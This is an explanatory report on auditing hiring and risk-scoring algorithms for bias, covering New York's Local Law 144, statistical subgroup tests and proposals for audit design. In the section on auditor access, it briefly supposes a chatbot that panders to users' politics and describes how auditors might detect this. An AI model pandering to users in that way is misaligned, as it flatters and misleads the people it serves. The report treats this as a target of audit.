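More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some bad results. But nobody can calculate how common such ratios are among all the tools in use, because the number of tools and the results of unpublished audits are unknown.

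### What the auditors experienced

Employers must arrange the audit, but vendors usually hold the data. Several of the practitioners that Groves and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting the data, and one described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made access harder.

The rules leave the choice of records largely to the people involved in the audit. One auditor told the researchers that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's data that would give excellent results. The auditor denied doing this, and the study does not show how often it happens. The department asks auditors to explain any limit on the period or region they cover, but readers cannot check the explanation without the data.

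Some auditors said people in the field still guess race and sex from names, although the department forbids it. One client with no data on sex assumed half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. A calculation built on that assumption can't show whether the tool treats women differently.

The interviews also raised doubts about auditors' independence. The rules bar auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, or who helped to develop the tool, but the city does not approve or accredit auditors. Some of those interviewed also advised the clients they audited, and two pointed out that US law restricts the advice financial auditors can give their clients. Others thought working closely with a client led to better data and a better audit. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit, arguing that it was independent.

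### Enforcement

The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool if they never learn that an employer used it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

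The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were possible violations of Local Law 144, so they don't show that 17 tools discriminated. DLA Piper also reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

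The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures, and interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August by two employment lawyers, still describes the employer's duties as a yearly audit, a posted summary and a notice to candidates.

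Better enforcement may well make the published results look worse. In the earlier example, suppose that fear of a fine leads half of the employers with bad results to publish, instead of 10%. The share of published audits that look good would fall from 89% to 62%, even though no tool had changed. A reader who used published audits to measure fairness in hiring would conclude that the law had done harm.

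### The case for the law

Local Law 144 has nevertheless produced public information that did not exist before. Wright and colleagues describe New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Before the law, outsiders depended on companies that cooperated, such as pymetrics, or on tests they could run as customers. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the published audits into a public dataset that includes results for combinations of race and sex.

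The fixed formula also makes some mistakes easy to detect. An outsider can see that a ratio of 1.2 is wrong, or that a selection rate does not match the numbers beside it. The Comptroller's staff could challenge the department's review because both checked the same published documents against the same rules. Such checks would have been much harder if the law had only required companies to test for fairness in some appropriate way.

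Some of the law's benefits may be inside companies. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to document their systems and discuss them with a wider range of staff. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, but this may not have reduced discrimination, since human recruiters may be more biased than the tools. The law does not require employers to publish figures on hiring done without automated tools. One auditor described the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

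The department could correct several of the faults while keeping a fixed metric. It could require results for each employer as well as the pool, or replace the median with the pass mark that the employer uses. Adding age or disability would be harder, because employers would need to collect more sensitive information from applicants, many of whom already decline to give their race or sex.

### The current law in the United States and the European Union

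The threat of federal enforcement behind the four-fifths rule has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department's opinion against the employment guidelines and the proposal to rescind them followed in 2026. These changes don't repeal the federal statute or the city's law, but they give employers less reason to fix a low ratio and may make them less afraid to publish one.

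According to the Washington Legal Foundation, an Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against any protected class, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. The law covers more kinds of discrimination than New York City's audits do, but it does not specify what employers should calculate. Illinois has postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices but no audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test but lets them choose the scope.

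The EU's AI Act treats AI used in employment as high-risk. Its duties for such systems include examining training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A regulation postponing these duties for stand-alone systems used in employment, education and credit assessment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Other parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

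The same amendment may ease the shortage of demographic data that weakens New York's audits. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis in EU data protection law for processing personal data to detect bias in some cases.

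## Testing more subgroups: methods and statistical limits

New York's auditors calculate impact ratios for 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Adding two age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability would turn those 14 into 56, many with only a few applicants. An auditor can test each group in turn or use an algorithm to search for the groups a system treats worst. Either way, the number of people in each group limits which disparities the audit can detect.

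### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns and colleagues, who named fairness gerrymandering, also designed a way to search for it. They multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population and require that

share of people in the subgroup × |overall selection rate − subgroup's selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. If γ is 0.01, the selection rate of a subgroup containing half of all applicants may differ from the overall rate by 2 percentage points, and that of a subgroup containing a tenth may differ by 10. A subgroup of 1% passes whatever its gap. Kearns and colleagues argue that some allowance of this kind is necessary because nobody can measure the rates of very rare subgroups reliably. But it is most lenient towards small minorities, who are often the people an intersectional audit is supposed to protect.

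The auditor searches for subgroups by training a second model to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. If this model is more accurate than always guessing the more common decision, the people for whom it predicts one decision, or everyone else, form a subgroup that the system treats differently.

Kearns and colleagues also use this search to train fairer classifiers, in a game between two algorithms called the Learner and the Auditor. The version they ran compares false positive rates and works like this:

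1. The Learner starts with some classifier.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, averaged over all the classifiers so far.
3. If that gap is above γ, the Auditor adds a penalty for it.
4. The Learner trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus the average of all penalties so far.
5. The two repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The final system chooses one of the classifiers at random for each decision.

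Because of that last step, the same loan applicant could be accepted on one day and refused on the next.

A slower version of the procedure is guaranteed to reach nearly the best accuracy possible within the tolerance, as long as the subgroups have reasonably simple definitions and both algorithms can solve their prediction problems. The algorithms may not be able to solve them. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always find a violation, even among simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that every subgroup is within the tolerance.

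The researchers tested the procedure on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor could define subgroups by any weighted score of 18 attributes related to race, such as the racial make-up of the population and the police force. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The classifiers ranged from a 12% error rate with a weighted gap of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with almost no gap that the Auditor could find. With a weighted gap of 0.025, a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data could have a false positive rate that differs from the average by 25 percentage points. The researchers measured fairness on the training data, so the gaps may be larger on new data.

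### Calibration for many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to risk scores. Suppose a bank scores 100 people from a poor community. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the other eighty have a 15% chance, so the average is 30%. A model that scores all 100 people at 30% is calibrated for the community, but the bank would probably refuse the twenty who are likely to repay.

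Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, such as all groups defined by a combination of four recorded attributes. If one of those groups consists of the twenty good borrowers, the model has to score them at about 90%.

The training algorithm starts with any set of scores. It searches for a group and a score level at which the average outcome differs from the score by more than a set tolerance, moves those scores towards the observed average, and repeats until it finds no more. Checking the same data repeatedly could fit the model to chance patterns, so the researchers use techniques from privacy research to prevent this.

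The guarantee covers every group in the collection above a minimum size, apart from a small fraction of each group's members. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that part of the requirement. Computing time is a bigger problem, because checking a million groups one by one would take a thousand times as long as checking a thousand. A faster search is not always possible, since the task is as hard as the learning problem behind Kearns and colleagues' search.

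Greater precision also requires much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The guarantee for the original algorithm, converted to the same measure, implied about 128 times as much. If the collection of groups is small and fixed, the factor is about four. This measure weights each group's error by the group's size, so a small group can still have badly wrong scores.

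Multicalibration reduces a model's accuracy very little, and large corrections to the model's scores tend to improve it. This makes it easier to persuade a vendor to adopt multicalibration than equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so lowering their predicted risk to equalise error rates would help nobody.

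But the method assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. The hospital score that predicted costs instead of illness could have been multicalibrated for cost and still passed over sick Black patients. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data, and that there are arguments for deliberately correcting past discrimination.

### Flagging groups with a known error rate

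In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) provide two procedures for assessing how far an auditor can trust a gap found in one particular group. Neither of the previous methods does this. The two procedures need only predictions and outcomes that the developer did not use in training.

One procedure certifies that groups are treated adequately. The auditor computes every group's gap, then draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and computes the gaps again. The auditor repeats this several hundred times to see how far the gaps move by chance, then puts a margin around each estimate, wider for smaller groups, so that all the margins contain the true gaps at once with, say, 95% probability. The groups may overlap, and there may be infinitely many, as with every possible age range.

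The other procedure flags groups whose gap exceeds a tolerance. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Bommasani and colleagues applied to pymetrics' records. The proof of this limit covers groups that do not overlap. It also covers overlapping groups if the measure is yes-or-no, such as whether the system made an error.

Testing a few thousand groups takes little computation. With 1,000 groups and 500 random datasets, the auditor calculates 500,000 gaps. For infinitely many groups, auditors can use a shortcut to certify some simple types, such as ranges of one variable, but it makes small groups harder to certify, even when the system treats them adequately. To flag groups from an infinite collection, Cherian and Candès suggest searching for suspicious groups in one half of the data and testing them on the other half.

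These guarantees hold for large samples. In one simulation with 400 records, the certification procedure issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials, against a target of 10%. With 1,600 records, it did so in 9.5% of trials.

Cherian and Candès applied the flagging procedure to ProPublica's data on 6,781 defendants with COMPAS scores. They tested several dozen combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average, allowing 10% of flags to be false. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young. The public dispute had been about race, and a comparison of Black and white defendants could not show this pattern by age.

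### How many people a test needs

Suppose a tool selects 40% of one group and 50% of another, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Here n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Halving the gap, to 45% against 50%, raises the requirement to about 1,560.

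If one group is only 1% of applicants, the comparison group of everyone else is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty. About 190 members of the small group are then enough to detect the gap, but an employer would need about 19,000 applicants to get that many. The average position in pymetrics' records drew about 2,400 applications, which would include about 24 from such a group. An audit of that position would have only a 17% chance of detecting the gap. The chance would reach 80% only if the tool selected about 25% of the group instead of 40%.

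Groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. Five yes-or-no attributes give 32 combinations, or cells. If each attribute applies to a fifth of applicants, independently of the others, only one applicant in 3,125 has all five. Finding 190 such people would take nearly 600,000 applicants.

Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how high a group's rejection rate must be for a test to show that the system disadvantages it. Suppose a tool rejects half of all applicants, including all four members of one group. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, or 6.25%, so even rejecting the whole group isn't significant at the 5% level.

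An auditor can at least report how uncertain each figure is. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A 20-point gap with an interval of 4 to 36 points scores 4, while a 12-point gap with an interval of −3 to 27 scores zero because the interval includes zero. The paper uses a related rule in training so that developers don't sacrifice accuracy to fix gaps that are only noise. But a score of zero may just mean that the group is small, so an auditor should also publish the interval.

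### False alarms and missed harms

If there are no real disparities, 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average and have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each result must reach the 0.25% level. In the example of 40% against 50%, with 385 people in each group, the correction cuts the chance of detecting the real gap from 80% to 41%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 730 people in each group.

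To compare the corrections, suppose an auditor runs 100 independent tests of this size. Ten of them involve a real gap of 40% against 50%, and in the other 90 the selection rates are equal. The approximate average results would be:

| Correction | Real gaps found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, allowing 10% false flags | 5 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, allowing 5% false flags | 4 | 0.2 |
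| Bonferroni | 2.5 | Less than 0.1 |

The Bonferroni correction almost eliminates false alarms but misses three-quarters of the harmed groups. Which error is worse depends partly on who it affects. A false alarm means the vendor has to investigate and may damage its reputation, while a missed disparity harms the people the system rejects.

Researchers disagree about where to be strict. Cherian and Candès consider it worse to certify a group wrongly than to flag one wrongly, so they hold flags to a looser standard. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, note that formally declaring a violation can have serious consequences, and propose separate tests for formal findings and early warnings. Both kinds of test check whether a gap exceeds a preset limit. With the paper's settings and plenty of data, a gap exactly at the limit sets off the formal test 5% of the time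 and the most sensitive early-warning test 12.6% of the time. For a gap well inside the limit, the formal test's false alarm rate falls towards zero as data accumulates, while the early-warning test's rate stays near 5%.

Using two tests makes sense if a warning leads to more data collection and only the formal test leads to penalties. If nobody follows up on the warnings, people in small groups are no better off.

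### When an audit fails without showing it

Even with enough people, an auditor may use a method that doesn't work under the audit's conditions. *KAISEN*, published in July 2026, tested each part of a clinical audit on simulated patients, for whom the researchers knew the true cause of every disparity. They simulated 16 diseases with 12,000 patients each and compared groups on 15 attributes, including race, income, insurance and housing. They ran each disease on three random versions of the population, for 48 runs in all.

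| Part of the audit | When it failed | What the output showed |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | The smallest group had too few real cases | "Not significant", as if there were no disparity |
| Diagnosis of the cause | The auditor checked the wrong input features | No material disparity in 36 of 48 runs, and the wrong cause in the other 12 |
| Diagnosis of the cause | Two causes were present at once | A problem in all 48 runs, but only one cause named each time |
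| Recalibration of scores for each group | The auditor relied on it to reduce error-rate gaps | Better calibration in 33 of 48 runs, but smaller error-rate gaps in only 19 |
| Monitoring for changes over time | The alarm setting did not suit the population | Nothing when it missed a change, and ordinary alarms when nothing had changed |

The size of a gap can be misleading without a significance test. The error-rate gap by race averaged 27 points and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap by food security was smaller, at 19 points, but was significant for all 16 because the groups were larger. The smallest food security group contained about 123 real cases on average, compared with nine in the smallest racial group. The gap by age averaged 11 points and was never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only age gaps of about 33 points or more. The largest gap, 70 points,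 was between combinations of race and insurance, but the researchers had not planned to test combinations, and some contained only about 30 patients.

The diagnosis was correct in all 144 runs where only one cause was present and the auditor checked the right features. When the auditor checked the wrong features, the diagnosis never identified the real cause, and a hospital that received this result would have no reason to keep looking for it.

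The monitor detected 40 of 48 simulated declines at its middle setting, after about 3,000 more patients on average. All 27 of its false alarms came from one of the three versions of the population, and seven of its eight misses came from another. A hospital therefore can't assume that an alarm setting chosen elsewhere will work for its own patients.

These rates depend on how the researchers built the simulation and may not apply to real hospitals. Their remedy takes little work, though. Next to each result, auditors can report the smallest gap they could have detected and the features they checked for possible causes. Readers could then tell whether an audit that found no disparity had looked properly for one.

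### Missing group labels

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* tested how missing group data affects which of several mitigations an audit recommends. The paper hid the race and sex of 20% to 100% of people from the mitigations.

When labels were missing, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when the audit was rerun with complete labels and a different random seed and sample. An auditor who published only the first figure would have blamed missing data for ordinary instability. The comparison is rough because each rerun also used different people. It is also optimistic about real audits, because the paper measured the results with true labels, which an auditor with missing data wouldn't have.

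The paper proposes a nine-field disclosure standard under which audits would publish, among other things, a baseline for every rate, the mitigations they compared, and the effects on intersectional subgroups. The list of mitigations matters because some do nothing without group labels. When all the labels were hidden, several options produced identical predictions, and a tie-breaking rule decided which one the audit recommended.

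Subgroup comparisons also need a baseline. Threshold optimization is a mitigation that gives each group its own cutoff. When it was used, the worst-served combination of race and sex changed in 73.4% of the cases where combinations fared worse. It also changed in 58.4% of comparable reruns with no mitigation. An audit that identifies the worst-served group should therefore report how often that group changes on a rerun.

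### Estimating race from names and addresses

If people don't state their race, an auditor can estimate it, as Meta does, from surnames and ZIP codes. The usual method combines two census statistics:

probability of a race ∝ share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race living in that ZIP code

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a ZIP code contains 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives a ratio of 0.4 × 0.02 to 0.6 × 0.005, or 8 to 3, so a person with that surname in that ZIP code has a 73% chance of being Black.

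Mistakes in these labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the measured rates are 42.5% and 49.5%. The impact ratio appears to be 0.86 instead of 0.80.

That calculation assumes that the labeling errors are unrelated to selection, which is often untrue. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the method relies heavily on ZIP code and tends to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas. Suppose 40% of Black applicants live in such areas, and the tool selects 47.5% of them and 35% of the rest. The overall rate for Black applicants is still 40%, but if the method labels only those living elsewhere as Black, the measured rate is 35% and the impact ratio is about 0.70. Estimating race can therefore create an apparent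 violation as well as hide a real one.

An auditor could check for both problems by asking a random sample of applicants for their race and comparing the answers with the estimates. New York's ban on estimating race avoids these errors but leaves many applicants out of the calculation. Where the law allows it, an auditor could report the results with and without estimated race, and how much they differ.

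### Privacy

Applicants have good reasons not to tell an employer their race, disability or religion. They may fear that the employer will use the answer against them, and they can't easily check a promise that it won't. Estimating the answer from their name overrides their choice not to give it and may label them in a way they would reject.

The opposing argument is that nobody can measure a disparity without data on group membership. One compromise is to have an outside body collect voluntary answers, link them to the system's decisions and give the employer only group totals. That body would then hold sensitive records that someone could steal or demand in court.

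Totals can also reveal individuals' results. If a report shows that a tool selected neither of the two Native American women who applied, anyone who knows one of them learns her result. Adding random noise to the counts prevents this but makes small groups even harder to measure. If noise changes the number selected by five, the selection rate shifts by half a percentage point in a group of 1,000 but by 25 points in a group of 20.

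### Who decides which groups count

The best argument for using legal categories is that legislators and courts have already decided that these groups deserve protection, and their members can act on a bad result. A fixed list also stops a vendor from choosing convenient groups, and a short list gives each test more statistical power. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 50% requires about 570 people per group for five tests and about 920 for 100 tests. But laws differ in what they cover and change slowly. The Uniform Guidelines leave out age, the attribute behind most of the flags in the COMPAS data.

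A statistical search can find disparities that legislators did not anticipate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for protecting any group that a computation can identify from the data, whether or not its definition mentions race or sex. They add that this avoids using sensitive attributes to single out groups, which can be illegal. But a search may return a group that nobody recognises, such as everyone above some value on a weighted score of 18 attributes, and no organisation will complain on its behalf. Cherian and Candès therefore suggest using a decision tree, which defines groups by a few readable conditions. A search is also limited to the recorded data, so it can't find discrimination against disabled applicants if nothing in the records indicates disability.

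People affected by a system may know about failures that the data does not record. The transgender Uber drivers who were locked out of their accounts found a problem that tests with only male and female categories could not detect. One such case is enough to show that something is wrong, though measuring how often it happens would take many more. Affected people can also say which errors hurt most, which should influence the choice of metric. But auditors may hear mainly from well-organised groups, and a company may pick whom to consult.

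An audit can combine all three approaches. It could use all the data to test the legal categories and the groups that affected people nominate, then search one half of the data for further groups and check them on the other half. The check would include half as many members of each further group as a test on all the data, so the smallest gap it could detect would be about 40% larger.

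## Changing how audits are designed: hidden tests, wider access and continuing measurement

Testing the right groups does little good if a vendor knows the test in advance and prepares for it, or if the auditor never gets the records that would show a disparity. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but most are untested on real companies, so much of the argument for them comes from the failures of existing audits.

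### Hidden and rotating tests

In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library to see how many scams they could find. According to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished, Meta employees identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Meta says this removed the scams from its platforms as well as from the library. Even so, the regulators could learn little from a clean search result about scams that other searches would have found.

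A regulator could make this harder by keeping the measure secret until the audit. In the earlier example of two competing tasks, an audit of the sex gap moved the vendor from 4 weeks on each gap to 8 on sex and 2 on age. If the regulator tosses a coin to decide which gap to test, and the vendor cares about its average reward, a week spent on either gap is worth an extra 1.5, compared with 3 when only the sex gap is audited. The vendor then spends 5 weeks on each. With ten possible gaps, the average extra reward for a week on any one of them would fall to 0.3, so the regulator would have to offer a larger reward to keep the same incentive.

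A regulator who measures the sex gap one year and the age gap the next can't tell whether either has improved. It's also hard to justify fining a company for failing a standard it could not have known about. The regulator could mostly address both problems by publishing the full list of possible measures and pass marks, testing the same one every year, and choosing the others at random. Vendors would then know every standard they might have to meet, but not which of the other measures would be tested that year. They could still neglect anything that was not on the list.

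Auditors also need a supply of new test cases. Raji and colleagues built their face benchmark from a public collection of photographs and thought products would inevitably overfit to it.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose hiding which cases the auditor uses, while the measure stays public. They are concerned with a company that gives auditors different answers from the ones it gives customers. If the company knows which people are in the test, the number of answers it must change to pass is at least

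(true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

With 200 people in each of two groups, hiding one percentage point takes only two changed answers. The proposed audit works like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The company records its system's answer to every case and commits to these answers cryptographically, so that it can't alter them later.
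3. The auditor draws a random sample from the pool and looks up the answers using private information retrieval, a method that prevents the company from seeing which records the auditor reads.
4. The sample includes a few check cases for which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, for example from using the product as an ordinary customer. If the company has changed any of these answers, the auditor catches it.

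Suppose a tool has a gap of 10 points, the limit is 5, and the auditor tests 1,000 people from each of two groups. A company that knows the sample can pass by changing 50 of the 2,000 answers, or 2.5%. If the auditor draws the sample from a pool of 10,000, the company has to change answers throughout the pool. Changing 250 of them, also 2.5%, would give it about an even chance of passing. For a 95% chance, it would have to change about 410, or 4.1%, to allow for an unlucky sample. If the auditor uses 20 check cases that the company can't recognise, raising the share of changed answers from 2.5% to 4.1% raises the chance of catching the company from 40% to about 57%.

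The improvement comes entirely from that safety margin, so a company that accepts a 50% chance of failing is no easier to catch than before.

In simulations with data on credit, criminal justice and online hate speech, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. It worked badly on the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool and the chance of detection stayed very small even with 50 check cases. The method requires little computation, and one lookup in a one-gigabyte database took about a tenth of a second. It makes answers harder to fake, but the company still knows the measure and can neglect whatever the measure leaves out.

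### Auditing how a system is built

Testing a product's outputs can miss flaws in the choices the company made when building it. Raji and colleagues' benchmark measured how often products named celebrities correctly, but not whom the companies had counted as celebrities. Of the people on Clarifai's list whom the researchers could match to ethnicity labels, 74.5% were white and 8.2% were Black. For Microsoft, whose list they estimated from a dataset the company had published, the figures were 37.3% and 21.1%.

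They therefore want auditors to examine how companies develop, test and document their products, and compare this with tax enforcement. They write that auditors in Australia and Malaysia looked beyond the financial documents companies submitted and checked whether the companies followed a set process for complying with tax law. Companies audited this way later paid more of their taxes.

The comparison with tax has two weaknesses. The studies behind it concern procedural justice and trust, which in tax research usually mean whether taxpayers feel that the authority treats them fairly, and that is different from inspecting a company's procedures. Tax law also defines what a company owes, whereas no development process guarantees a fair model.

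Pymetrics had a written procedure for re-testing its models, but Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions.

An auditor can guard against this by checking what the procedure produced. Brookings suggests examining a random sample of a vendor's models, with separate samples for different types of model or job if necessary. A random sample of 30 of those 772 positions would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 82. The auditor could then ask when staff re-tested each position, what ratio they found and what they did about it. Sampling takes far less work than auditing every position, and a vendor that doesn't know which positions the auditor will pick has to keep all its records in order.

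### Wider access and trade secrets

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access. They distinguish several kinds of access, including these:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example of use in a fairness audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Swapping names on résumés |
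| White-box | The full model, including its internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Checking whether the model infers an applicant's race |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Tracing a disparity to the outcome the vendor chose to predict |

A chatbot that might pander to its users' politics illustrates the value of white-box access. An auditor with black-box access can't rule out pandering even after thousands of conversations, but one with white-box access can train a second model to guess from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no such model can tell, the chatbot probably can't treat the two differently. Successful guesses prove less, because the chatbot may detect a user's politics without acting on them.

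Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for misusing what they learn. AI auditors could work in a secure room at the company, run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model, or develop them on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. Remote access is the least mature of these options, because an auditor who can request enough internal information may be able to reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

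Cen and Alur favour black-box tests that work on any vendor's system, and think that full access is often unnecessary. They say the evidence from such tests clearly concerns the system itself, but acknowledge that it can't show a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They compare an audit to a trial to decide how much further access to grant. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and decides in advance how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. The auditor then needs whatever access could produce that evidence.

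For fairness audits, records of decisions may be more useful than code or a model's internals. Records of real applications were needed to reveal the adverse impact at pymetrics, and patients' diagnoses were needed to reveal the flaw in the hospital score. Because such records describe people's health and careers, the main obstacle to sharing them is privacy. A secure room can protect privacy as well as it protects trade secrets.

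### Proving that a fairer model exists

Access matters most to people who go to court. In the United States, a lawsuit over unequal outcomes in hiring generally has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a practice leads to different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a business need.
3. The claimant shows that the employer could have met the same need with a less discriminatory alternative.

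The third step seems to require a rejected applicant to build a rival to the vendor's model, which takes computing power, expertise and data that few claimants have. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen et al., 2025) proposes a way to show that a better model exists without building it.

They start from a curve that gives, for each size of gap between two groups, the lowest prediction error that a model could achieve. If the contested model lies well above this curve, the vendor could have reduced the gap without making predictions worse. Tracing the curve directly would mean training many models as large as the vendor's. The main result of the paper is a formula for an upper bound on it, which in simplified form is

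lowest error = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + f(gap)

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and f, which has three more constants, describes how the error changes with the gap. N and D appear only in terms separate from f, so a bigger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. A claimant can therefore find the shape with small models and calculate how far the curve would drop for a model as large as the vendor's.

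Suppose the vendor's model has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 12 percentage points. Among the claimant's small models with a 4-point gap, the lowest error is 0.48. If the formula predicts that the error would be 0.09 lower at the vendor's model size, then a model with a 4-point gap and an error of 0.39 should be possible. It would discriminate less than the vendor's model and predict slightly better.

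The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data the vendor used. The vendor can keep the model itself secret. Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to estimate the seven constants, though more would be better.

Cen and colleagues trained about 300 models of each size on artificial data. More than one set of constants fitted the curves for different model sizes well. This could be a problem in court, because two sets that give similar predictions for small models may give different predictions for a large one, and each side would choose the set that helped its case. The formula also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that group membership shifts everyone's underlying score by the same amount. Cen and colleagues have not yet tested it on real data and don't know how judges would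 receive it. They suggest it could at least help a claimant persuade a court to order the company to hand over more information.

The formula covers only the difference in selection rates between two groups, so a claimant who used it would still have to check other gaps separately.

### Measuring the whole process

Brookings warns that small biases in individual hiring tools could add up. Suppose an employer uses four tools in turn to show the job ad, screen résumés, score video interviews and rank the finalists. If each tool selects women at 93% of the rate for men, each passes the four-fifths rule. But the ratios multiply, so women get through all four stages at 75% of the rate for men.

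No single vendor can discover this, because each has records of only one stage. The employer would have to link the records, which is a lot of work if the vendors store them differently. It should also keep the results for each stage, since disparities within a process can cancel out by the end, as they may have done in Barcelona.

Audits of a whole deployment can also assess whether an organisation should be using a system the way it does. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) set minimum ethical and legal standards for police face recognition in England and Wales. It applied them to three British police deployments, and none met them. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of error rates could not have produced this finding. However, the standards are the centre's own, and a police force can dispute a judgement about ethics more easily than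 a false positive rate.

### Measuring after deployment

An audit result can go out of date when a vendor updates its model or different people start applying. Regular measurement would show changes such as the narrowing of Barcelona's shortlisting gap. Cen and Alur consider black-box tests cheap enough to run continually.

The checks on Meta's housing ads, made every four months, are the best real example of continuing measurement so far. They missed the loss of reach because they covered only the settlement's measures, and more frequent checks of the same measures would have missed it too.

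Frequent testing also produces many false alarms. Suppose a vendor with 772 positions tests one group for each one every month. If all its models treated that group fairly, a cutoff of z = 1.96 would still flag about 230 results a year. Monthly numbers for a single position are also small, so the tests would miss most real gaps. A better approach is to add each month's data to the previous months' and use a stricter cutoff that allows for repeated testing, although this would take longer to detect a sudden change.

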